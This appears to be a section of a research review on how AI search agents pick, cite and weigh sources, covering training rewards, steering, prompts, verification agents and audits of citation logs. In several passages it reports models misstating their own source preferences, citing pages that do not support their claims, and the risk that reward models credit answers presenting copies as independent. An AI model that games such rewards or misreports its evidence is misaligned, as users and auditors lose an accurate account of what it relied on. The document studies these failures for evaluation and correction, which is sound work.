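The rule "Use reliable sources" is hard to test because two people can apply it to the same answer and reach opposite verdicts. A testable rule has to specify which subject it covers, what evidence a claim needs, how to count sources that copy one another, how to treat sources with a stake in the answer, and what to tell the user. The table gives an example of such a rule for questions about stopping a prescription drug.

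| Element | Possible rule | A clear breach |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | For questions about stopping a prescription drug, rely on regulators, treatment guidelines and clinical research | The answer rests on a famous surgeon's podcast about diabetes |
| Evidence | Support any success rate with a trial or a review of trials; if a newer trial conflicts with a guideline, report both with their dates | The agent read the trial but reports only the older guideline |
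| Copies | Count pages that repeat the same study or press release once | The answer cites "many clinics" that all quote one page |
| Conflicts of interest | Use a seller's page for its prices and terms, but look elsewhere for evidence that its product works | The answer takes a success rate from a clinic that sells the plan |
| Disclosure | Link each claim to the page it came from, and tell the user when no good source turned up | The answer credits the guideline with a figure from the clinic |

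The rule on conflicts of interest should also apply to what the model's developer publishes about its own products.

Detailed rules can't cover everything. A rule for prescription drugs doesn't apply to surgery or tax law, and it will miss some cases involving drugs too. If the only research on a rare drug is a report on six patients, the agent should describe that report and its limits instead of refusing to answer because there is no clinical trial. General values help in such cases, so there is good reason to keep them alongside the detailed rules. Detailed rules are most justified for subjects where a bad source can cause serious harm.

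Developers would also need to report results for source choice separately, because an overall score can hide a specific failure. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models comply with the Model Spec, and the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s overall. If one in twenty test cases concerned sources, a model could fail all of them and still pass 95% of the test.

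## Training and prompting models to weigh sources better

Developers can put a written rule about sources into practice by training the model, altering its internal activity while it runs, adding instructions to its prompt, or having another agent check its work. Researchers have tried all four methods on the biases described above, with mixed results.

### Rewarding answers that look well supported

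The first systems trained to cite the web learned from human judges. For OpenAI's WebGPT, a language model with a text-only browser, contractors demonstrated the task and compared answers (*WebGPT*, 2021). The judges considered whether an answer was relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references (He, 2021). The best version generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one rated highest by a second model, which was trained to predict the judges' choices. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the forum's own answers 69% of the time.

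*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that gave a word-for-word quotation with each answer. The software restricted quotations to text in the retrieved documents, so the model couldn't invent them. Human raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

GopherCite's two tests are whether an answer is plausible and whether its quotations support it. A rater applying them can catch an answer about semaglutide that quotes a study of a different drug, but an answer that quotes an online clinic's claim that most patients can stop after a year passes both. A rater who sees only the answer and its quotations can't tell that the model passed over a trial report, or that three quoted pages reworded one press release. WebGPT's judges also considered whether references were trustworthy, but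 on a medical question most raters are novices in Goldman's sense and may trust a source because they recognize its name.

Ordinary users seem to check citations even less. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes from the comparison website that also supplied Yang's citation counts. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Answers with more supporting citations were more likely to win the user's vote (coefficient 0.285), but so were answers with more irrelevant citations (0.273). In both cases, a one-unit advantage on the study's scale corresponds to a rise in the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%.

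These are correlations, so the number of links may not be the cause. Users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more links of both kinds. Still, training a model on such votes could easily teach it to add links whether or not they support anything.

Answers also did slightly better in the votes when they cited technical platforms, community blogs or social media, and slightly worse when they cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers and found that the Wikipedia article was often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about recent events. Voting against such answers is reasonable, but a model trained on the votes could learn to avoid Wikipedia in general, even for questions where it is a good source.

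### How correct labels can teach a shortcut

Song and colleagues showed that this can happen even when every training label is right. They trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to choose the better of two products for a shopper's request. They used direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training that minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad))])

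Here p is the probability the model gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before training, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. The loss falls whenever the good answer becomes more probable relative to the bad one, regardless of which feature of the text caused the change.

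The researchers removed the real shops' names and added invented ones, such as Kelto and Varnis. One shop in each pair was the target. The target's name appeared on the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of 5,000 training pairs. The models then chose between products that met the shopper's requirements equally well. The researchers repeated the experiment with Amazon as the target, against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress.

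| Share of training pairs in which the target shop had the better product | Later choices of an invented target shop | Later choices of Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

To be right every time, a model had to compare each product with the request. But in the 80% condition, choosing by the shop's name alone was right four times out of five, and it was easier than checking a list of requirements. Training therefore strengthened both habits, and when the products were equally good, the model chose by the shop's name.

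Real training data will often resemble the 80% condition, because some sites have better pages than others. Correctly labelled data can also bias a model. In the last row, training on 5,000 correctly labelled pairs turned a preference for Amazon into a strong preference against it, and checking only the labels would not have revealed the problem.

Balanced pairs almost completely removed the models' existing preference for Amazon. A developer can create them by showing each pair of products twice and swapping the shops' names the second time. The names then have no predictive value, so only the products can guide the choice.

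Ignoring the name did no harm in this test because the products were equal, but it can make the model less accurate when it can't judge the content. Suppose a hospital is right in 80% of its disagreements with online clinics, and the model can't tell from the text which side is right. A model that follows the hospital's name will be right 80% of the time, and one trained to ignore names will be right 50% of the time. Balancing is therefore safest where the model can check what matters, such as a product's size or price.

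### Training a model to discount copies

Repetition is a better target for training, because an exact copy of a claim adds no evidence. Schuster and colleagues retrained the smallest of the three Gemma 3 models they had tested, with 4 billion parameters, to answer as if it had seen each table only once. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to match it:

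L = λ × D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, no repeat) + (1 − λ) × D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, repeat)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student if repeating a table changes its answer. With λ at 0.2, the second term has four times the weight of the first.

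Suppose the teacher gives the registry's date for Sarah Kim's birthday a probability of 60%, but the student gives it only 30% after seeing the rival table twice. Then D is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. Training reduces D by moving the student's probability back towards 60%.

The training set was small. It contained 1,500 conflicts about 12 invented people, places and other entities, and its only sources were newspapers and private individuals. The researchers tested the model on 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources. They also prompted the model to consider credibility, so the results reflect the prompt as well as the training.

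When a government claim competed with an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government claim. When the rival claim came from a social media user, the effect fell by 78.3%, from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government claim rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

The method trains the student to reproduce the teacher's own answer, not to judge which sources are reliable. If the teacher trusts the wrong source, the student learns to do the same more consistently. The retrained model also distinguished less between two users who shared one table and two users who each had their own. That makes sense when the tables are identical, but a model that went too far would ignore a second source that had checked the facts independently.

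Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked just as well in this simple experiment. Training would be more valuable in cases like the twenty clinics that each reword the same advice, because software can't easily spot those copies, but nobody has shown that this training works on reworded text.

### Rewards for search agents

Developers train many search agents with reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a question several times, a scoring rule rates each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists many such rules. The simplest, used to train Search-R1, gives full marks if the final answer exactly matches the known correct answer.

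*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the weakness of this rule with four agents that all get full marks for correctly answering "1945". One cites two independent sources, one cites three pages that share an origin, one ignores a page that contradicts the answer, and one cites that page as support.

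The researchers then examined 256 real runs by Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. An automatic check had already passed every answer as correct. In 85 runs, several links led back to a single source. In another 32, Yuanbao overlooked a disagreement between the retrieved pages. It handled the evidence well at every step in only 85 runs.

Several newer rewards look at the evidence as well as the answer:

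- *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds a reward for cited evidence. In its example runs, an agent trained without this reward guessed some of the people or things that a question described. The agent trained with it kept searching until it had confirmed every condition in the question.
- *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) scores a report against a list of criteria, then adds smaller rewards for format, for the quality of the citations behind each claim, and for searching enough.
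- *STAMP* (2026) points out that agents usually get a single score for a whole run, so a useless search earns as much credit as the one that found the answer. Its method gives extra credit to the step that first turned up the verified evidence.

These rewards mainly concern whether the evidence supports a claim, and a false page can support a false claim perfectly well.

*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses "source" differently, to mean either the search results or the model's memory. For each query, the system runs a search and separately asks the model what it remembers, without showing it the reasoning so far. The agent then states which of the two it is relying on and gets a reward if its answer matches that material. With the smaller of two models, about 4% of runs contained reasoning that the available information didn't support, compared with 16% for Search-R1. The method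 addresses the problem of models answering from memory and adding a link afterwards. But every search used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the agent never had to choose between publishers.

*SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026) does score the credibility of sources. It trains a small model to decide which of several agents should handle a query, and part of the reward is:

content quality = α × relevance + (1 − α) × trust

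A language model assigns both the relevance and trust scores, so any preference it has for famous names affects the reward. With α at 0.7, overrating a famous site's trust by 0.3 adds 0.09 to its combined score, enough to outscore an equally trustworthy page whose relevance is 0.12 higher.

The most detailed attempt is Zhao and colleagues' reward model, a small language model that scores how an answer uses its sources. It checks in order whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether more than one source supports it, whether those sources are independent, and whether the answer acknowledges any conflict among sources. If there is a conflict, it also checks that the answer attributes each view to its source and weighs the sources' authority and dates sensibly. An answer scores from 1 to 7, depending on how far through these checks it gets.

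The researchers used this score alone to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write answers from fixed search results. A different model graded answers to 512 questions, and the average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers whose main claim had no relevant citation | 36% | 4% |
| Answers that failed on independence, among those with several supporting sources | 43% | 35% |
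| Answers that overlooked a conflict, among those with independent sources | 39% | 35% |
| Answers that passed every step | 5% | 10% |

Most of the gain came from adding citations. The model also became somewhat better at finding independent support and slightly better at noticing conflicts, but these two rows are only a rough guide because different questions reached each step before and after training. The reward didn't depend on whether the answer was true, so a higher score doesn't mean the model made fewer factual errors.

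Rewarding independence can also backfire. If all the retrieved pages trace back to one press release, an honest answer can't score above 3, but the reward model might give a higher score to an answer that presents the copies as independent. Zhao and colleagues therefore analysed such questions separately.

Their system also supplies an authority level with every document. The model can learn from this to use the levels sensibly, but not to determine them for an unfamiliar site. Whoever assigns the levels still decides which publishers count as reliable.

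An artificial web could provide a more objective standard, because its designers decide which sites publish false information. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) describes one built to test agents. Its reliable sites don't publish more often than its unreliable ones, so an agent can't succeed by trusting the sites that publish most. Unreliable sites have credibility scores from 0.1 to 0.4, and reliable ones from 0.6 to 0.9. The designers left out sites between 0.4 and 0.6 because models in pilot tests struggled to tell them from the others. On the real web, many hard choices probably involve sites in that range.

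### Subtracting an "expertise" direction

Researchers can change a model's behavior without retraining it by altering its internal activity. Mammen and colleagues tried this on models that followed a physician's wrong answer. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers wrote correct answers to about 90 questions in the style of people with different levels of expertise, without mentioning any title. For example, an expert's explanation of the gene-editing tool CRISPR mentions double-stranded breaks in DNA, while a beginner's compares it to find-and-replace in a word processor.

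For each layer, they calculated the difference between the average activations for the two styles:

v = average(expert style) − average(beginner style)

They then subtracted v from the activations while the model answered medical exam questions that came with a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer. This moved accuracy back towards its level without any endorsement, and it worked best in the middle third of the layers. Adding v made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive. Since the researchers built v from writing style alone, its effect on how the model responds to endorsers' titles suggests that models represent expert style and expert rank in overlapping ways.

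Mammen and colleagues report the effect of subtracting v only for wrong endorsements, but a developer would also need to know its effect on correct ones. With endorsements from a physician who is right 90% of the time, one of their models would gain about 31 points of accuracy. If subtracting v made that model ignore endorsements, it would lose that gain. Subtracting v could also make a search agent give less weight to a regulator's warning, since the subtraction applies to whatever the model reads.

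### Instructions that name a goal, and instructions to be neutral

The prompt is the easiest thing to change, but telling a model to be neutral does little. In some of Khan and colleagues' tests, telling models not to favour any news outlet made them choose left-leaning and centrist articles more often.

Naming a specific goal worked better than asking for neutrality. In the test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when the prompt asked it to focus on cost. It chose the fastest offer 53.9% of the time without guidance and 69.3% when asked for fast delivery. The model could read prices and delivery times from the offers, but it would have to know how much an outlet's name was affecting its choice to follow an instruction to be neutral.

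Song and colleagues compared three ways of reducing a model's preference for one shop over another. The products met the same requirements, and each figure below is the share of trials in which the model chose the product from the shop it already favoured.

| Model | No change | Same suitable price added to both products | Told that a shop's address says nothing about price | Told that the other shop is usually cheap |
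|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Supplying the price helped the two smallest open models most. The other three kept most of their preference, so a missing price can explain only a small part of it.

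Telling the models that the address was irrelevant to price had almost no effect, much like the instruction to be neutral about news. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap reduced the preference in every model, but it did so by adding an opposing assumption. GPT-5.4-nano's 51.7% looks fair only because the two assumptions roughly cancelled out. The instruction also requires the developer to know which shop the model disfavours, and it would mislead the model whenever that shop was expensive.

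### Checking claims during and after the research

Deep research systems have time to verify what they find, and Zhu and colleagues tested two ways of getting one such system, DeerFlow, to do this when its search results contained false documents. The first was a prompt that told the agent to treat its findings as unverified until something else confirmed them, to support important claims with primary or independent sources, and to qualify or omit claims that rested on weak evidence. The second was another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, running its own searches.

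| Protection | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Second agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Both methods helped, and combining them worked best for two of the three models. With the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the prompt alone reduced adoption from 76% to 57% and the second agent alone reduced it to 58%, but using both reduced it only to 62%. If the two had caught errors independently, using both would have reduced adoption to about 44%.

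The second agent used the same model as the first and searched the same collection, including its false documents. It could therefore find the same false document and take it as confirmation. A checker with a different model and search engine would be more independent, though two models may still share some source preferences.

The experiment counted false conclusions but not true conclusions that a stricter agent might leave out, such as a finding about a rare drug based on a report on six patients.

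### Which interventions remove a bias

An intervention removes a bias if it stops an irrelevant cue from affecting the answer. If the intervention only pushes the answer in the opposite direction, it offsets the bias, and the result is fair only when the push and the bias happen to be equally strong. Removing a cue's influence can also do harm if the cue carried information.

| Intervention | Effect on the bias | Information at risk |
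|---|---|---|
| Balanced training pairs | Removed the preference between shops almost completely | A site's real record, where the model can't judge the content |
| Training against repetition | Removed most of the effect of exact copies | Independent confirmation, if the model treats it as a copy |
| Reward for independent sources and handling conflicts | Reduced failures to use independent sources or notice conflicts | Little, if the authority levels are right |
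| Subtracting an "expertise" direction | Weakened deference to a wrong expert | The advice of experts who are right |
| Instruction to be neutral | Little or none | Little, since it changes little |
| Supplying the missing fact | Removed the part that came from guessing | None |
| Instruction favouring the other shop, or training pairs tilted against a favoured one | Offset the preference, or reversed it | The favoured site's real advantages |
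| Verification prompt or second agent | Caught some false conclusions without changing the underlying preference | True claims with only weak support |

Supplying the missing fact about a source is the safest of these approaches, and a search agent can often find that fact by opening the page instead of guessing from the site's name. Training models not to give repeated claims extra weight is the next easiest to justify, at least when the repetitions are exact copies.

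Names and titles are harder to train for, because a model should sometimes rely on them. It should trust a regulator over an anonymous seller about an approved dose, but it shouldn't prefer one booking site to another because of its name when both offer the same room. Training the model to give all names less weight would improve the second choice but worsen the first. To detect this, a developer would have to test the model both on questions where the better-known source is right and on questions where it is wrong.

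## How source choice can be audited

A developer can test its own model and read every step of a search. An outside auditor usually has only the question, the answer and the links. With these, an auditor can count how often an assistant cites each site and check whether the cited pages support the answer. It is much harder to find out which pages the model received but did not cite, or which ones affected what it wrote.

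### Why asking the model isn't enough

Schuster and colleagues found that the source preference a model states can be the opposite of the one it acts on, so asking a model which sources it trusts is the easiest audit but an unreliable one. The 13 models they tested also agreed more in their replies than in their choices. On a scale where 1 means that all models rank the sources identically, agreement was 0.77 for replies and 0.59 for choices.

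Khan and colleagues found that models varied widely in how closely their stated rankings of real outlets, journals and shops matched the rankings implied by their choices. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X, but its choices between articles gave more weight to large followings. Some mismatch is reasonable, because a general question about trust doesn't specify the subject of the article. Still, an auditor who wants to predict a model's choices needs to test it on actual choices, under conditions close to ordinary use.

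*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compares models' stated trust with their choices in a betting task. In mid-2024, eight models rated their trust in human experts and in algorithms on a scale from 1 to 100, and every model rated human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The models then saw ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. Each was more accurate in half of the trials, but the models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks.

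The researchers repeated the experiment in January 2026 with newer models from the same companies. The newer models rated the two almost equally trustworthy on average and were much better at betting on the more accurate one. An audit of one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that models' descriptions of their own tendencies poorly predict their behaviour.

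### Pages that the links leave out

Citations are better evidence than a model's description of its own behavior, but they can be incomplete. Search Arena, the website where users compare two answers, logs what each model did. In a set of 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, produced by 11 models with web search switched on, 15.6% had no recorded search and 30% had no citations. Among answers from Google's Gemini models, 34% had no recorded search and 92% had no citations. For OpenAI's GPT-4o models, the figures were 24% and 25%.

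The logs for Perplexity's Sonar models listed a median of ten pages, and the models left a median of five uncited. A statistical model fitted to the logs predicts that, for a typical question about current affairs, Sonar and Gemini would each leave about three logged pages uncited, and GPT-4o only 0.2. GPT-4o's figure is probably low because its logs seem to omit most of the pages it didn't cite, not because it gave more credit. Its logs also lack 7% of the pages it did cite.

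These figures are based on the assumption that a model used every page in its log, although it may have ignored some. A link counts only if it appears in the text of the answer and matches the log. In data from the same website, Yang found that Google's models cited hundreds of news outlets, so the 92% for Gemini is probably due in large part to this strict definition.

A complete log would list every query, every page the search returned and its relevance score, the pages the agent opened, the text that entered its context window, and the pages it cited. The log could include a hash of each page, a short code computed from the page's address or content, so outsiders could check whether a particular page was in the log without seeing a copy of the page. Software for keeping such logs already exists. The obstacle is getting companies to agree on a format and release the records, which publishers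 could use to demand higher payments.

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can already get some of the logs needed for an audit. OpenAI logs the searches and the pages opened, and *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, one programmer's test of the tool, reports that developers can also request the addresses of all the pages consulted. OpenAI's *Input Items* lists the search results as an optional field. But ChatGPT often cites different pages than the developer interface does, so these logs can't replace logs from ChatGPT itself.

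An auditor also has to check what each field in a log contains. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, examined answers collected in July 2026. Perplexity's developer interface returns a field called "search_results", whose name suggests a list of everything the search found. In all 77 responses, it contained exactly the pages the answer cited. In 180 responses from ChatGPT's consumer product, only 5 of the 604 cited addresses appeared among the 1,481 search results displayed.

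The researchers withdrew a planned study that would have relied on Perplexity's field as a record of retrieval. They run a company that sells measurements of AI citations, so they had little reason to exaggerate this problem. They suggest that website owners could supply some of the missing evidence, because a site's server records when an AI system fetches a page. However, some systems don't fetch pages when they answer, and a fetched page may not affect the answer.

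To find out which page a model relied on, an auditor has to change or remove a page and run the model again, because even a perfect log can't show this.

### Whether the cited pages support the answer

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit that needs only the answer, its links and the linked pages. A language model splits the answer into statements and judges which of the listed sources support each one. These judgments are then compared with the answer's own citations. In the paper's example, there are ten pairs of statement and source in which the source supports the statement, so the answer could have had ten correct citations. It has seven citations, and four of them are correct.

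citation accuracy = correct citations / all citations = 4/7 = 57%

citation thoroughness = correct citations / all possible correct citations = 4/10 = 40%

Two more measures are the share of an answer's statements that are relevant to the question and the share of those relevant statements that no listed source supports. Another two are the share of listed sources that the answer never cites and the share needed to support its statements. The last two apply to debated questions. An answer is one-sided if it doesn't include points on both sides, and overconfident if it is also written with great certainty.

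In August 2025, the researchers asked nine public systems 303 questions. Of these, 168 were leading questions on debated topics, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 68% across the three AI search engines, You.com, Bing's chatbot and Perplexity. Perplexity gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the leading questions. The table shows the results for deep research modes.

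| System | One-sided answers to debate questions | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |

Some of these figures need caution. More than half of Perplexity's citations were correct, yet almost none of its relevant statements had support, which is possible only if most of the correct citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in the text. The ratings from the model that judged support correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.62 on 100 checks).

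One-sidedness isn't always a fault either, because the evidence on some questions favours one side. None of the eight measures rates the reliability of a source. An answer that accurately cites a supplement seller for a false claim would get full marks for citation accuracy.

Newer tests also find that working links are a poor guide to accurate citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. But the page supported the facts beside the link in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases.

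As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the drop could come from the scoring method, which applies a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences without links. A long report with few links would lose marks for sentences that those links were never meant to support.

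Other tests give very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one test in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research system to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites a finding that citations did not support 11% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews on non-medical topics. These tests used different questions and definitions, so an auditor can compare systems only within a single test.

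An auditor with internal logs can also find the step that caused an error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) did this for three open-source deep research systems. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem was wrong citations by the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. The system with smaller models invented content at every stage. Improving the orchestrator would therefore help the first two much more than the third.

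### Separating retrieval from citation

A site may get many citations because the search engine ranks it high or because the model favours it. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by comparing pages at the same rank in ordinary search results. Suppose 200 AI-written pages and 1,800 human-written pages each rank third for some query, and AI summaries cite 50 of the AI-written pages and 360 of the human-written ones. The citation rates are 25% and 20%, and rank can't explain the difference.

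The researchers applied this method to Google's AI Overviews, using queries on subjects such as health and money, where bad advice can do serious harm. The overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even when the pages ranked equally. The difference was greatest near the top of the results and came mainly from cited pages that weren't in the search results the researchers had collected.

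This doesn't prove that Google's model prefers AI-written text, because AI-written pages might match the question more closely or state the answer more plainly. Google says that AI Overviews may run several related searches for one question, so the system could have found the missing pages through queries the researchers never saw.

*10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, by the company Originality.ai, covers 29,000 such queries. The company classed 7.7% of the cited pages within Google's top 100 results as AI-generated, and 12.8% of those outside the top 100. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises a test of four chatbots by Allaham and Diakopoulos, in which a detector classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated.

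Originality.ai sells the detector it used. Even a good detector can greatly overstate the share of AI-written pages when that share is small. Suppose 6% of cited pages are AI-written, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages. It would flag 10.4% of cited pages, and nearly half of those would be human-written. An AI-written page can also be accurate, so these counts don't measure reliability.

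### Credibility ratings as a yardstick

Auditors often use credibility ratings to judge the cited sites, as in the tests of chat assistants described earlier. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), for example, uses scores from NewsGuard, whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100.

Two rating organisations may disagree about a site, so a careful auditor repeats the calculation with a second set of ratings, as the comparison of Grokipedia and Wikipedia did. If the two sets favoured different assistants, the audit wouldn't show which assistant chose better sources.

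An auditor should check what source ratings measure before using them. According to *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Media Bias/Fact Check bases its credibility tiers on factual accuracy, bias, and a site's traffic or age. Using these tiers to test whether a model relies too much on popularity would be partly circular, because high traffic can improve a site's rating.

Missing site ratings can be a serious problem for audits outside English. Suppose an assistant cites 100 sites in a small language, and only ten have ratings, one of them poor. The share of poor sites is 10% if the auditor drops the unrated sites and 1% if they count as acceptable, and neither figure is reliable. A better approach is to report how many sites are unrated and ask people who know the local media to assess a random sample of them.

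Ratings are also open to political objections. If a rater gives right-leaning outlets lower scores, an assistant that rarely cites them will look more credible. The rater may have found real differences in accuracy, but people who distrust the rater will distrust the audit too. An auditor can answer some of this criticism by publishing results separately for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets and checking a sample of individual claims.

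A language model could rate far more sites for little money. The three models in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites that it considers unreliable. But they rated some outlets higher or lower than NewsGuard did depending on the outlet's politics. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024), which tested GPT-4's labels for the political bias of news sites, recommends using them only alongside human judgement. Models from different developers also tend to favour the same outlets, so a model used as a rater may share the preferences that the audit is meant to test.

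### A small audit, worked out

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model favours outlet X over outlet Y when their articles are equally good. In a label swap, a model with no preference would choose X 50% of the time. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a preference if the true rate is 55%, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of independent article pairs needed is:

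n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

In this example, p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.55. The normal distribution gives 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% chance. The required sample is (0.98 + 0.418)² / 0.0025, or about 780 pairs. The auditor would report a preference if the model chose one outlet at least 418 times. Detecting a rate of 60% would take about 190 pairs, and detecting 52% would take about 4,900.

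**Position.** The auditor should show the model each pair in the four versions described earlier and average the four choices into one score. For 780 pairs, this takes 3,120 runs, but the sample size is still 780 because choices on the same pair aren't independent. Running 195 pairs four times would also give 780 choices, but the sample size would be 195. Articles about the same event aren't fully independent either.

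*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) showed that raw citation rates can overstate the effect of a page's position. In recorded searches, a GPT-5.4 agent cited 85% of the pages that first appeared at the top of the search results and 43% of those that first appeared fifth. The researchers then swapped the positions of two pages that supported the same fact and had the model rewrite only the final answer. The higher position raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 points in the main test but did not raise it in a second test. Most of the original gap probably arose because better pages rank higher. The 113 page pairs formed only 89 independent groups, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 8.5 points or more.

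Models favour a medical journal for health papers but not for computer vision papers, and an average over both would describe neither subject, so the auditor needs a full sample for each. Testing five subjects also increases the risk of a false alarm. Lowering that risk to 1% per subject keeps the risk of any false alarm at or below 5%, but raises the sample to about 1,160 pairs per subject.

When Selvam and Ghosh repeated identical trials, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. They estimate that this randomness caused 45% of the variance in their single-run results. If the same were true in this audit, running every trial twice would reduce the variance by about 22%, while doubling the number of pairs would halve it. New pairs are therefore the better use of extra runs, but the auditor still needs some repeats to measure the randomness.

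For live systems, Mehri and colleagues recommend running each question at least twice on the same occasion and repeating this on several days. In their ChatGPT data, the average Jaccard similarity between two lists of cited sites was 0.30 for lists from the same occasion and 0.28 for lists from different days. An auditor who ran each question once a day could easily mistake random variation between runs for daily change. Three runs are also too few to show that an assistant ignores a site, because a site that never appears in them could still have a true citation rate as high as 63%.

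A label swap uses texts the auditor supplied. To test source choice in an agent's own searches, the auditor can rotate the results through every position and calculate Bradley-Terry scores, as Song and colleagues did.

A reliable preference isn't always a fault, so the auditor should decide before the test which results would call for a correction.

| Result | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| On a drug's approved dose, the model favours the regulator over an anonymous seller | No correction, since the regulator is more reliable on this subject |
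| The model chooses one of two equally reliable outlets 55% of the time when their articles are equally good | Repeat the test with new pairs, and check whether the preference survives when the other outlet has the better article |
| The model accepts a weaker claim because of the name beside it | Correct it, starting with subjects where errors can cause serious harm |
| The model favours its developer's product over an equally good rival | Correct it if the preference disappears or reverses when the prompt names another developer |
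| The model believes a claim more after seeing an exact copy | Correct it, because the copy adds no evidence |

After a correction, the auditor should test the model on new questions, including some that the better-known source gets right.
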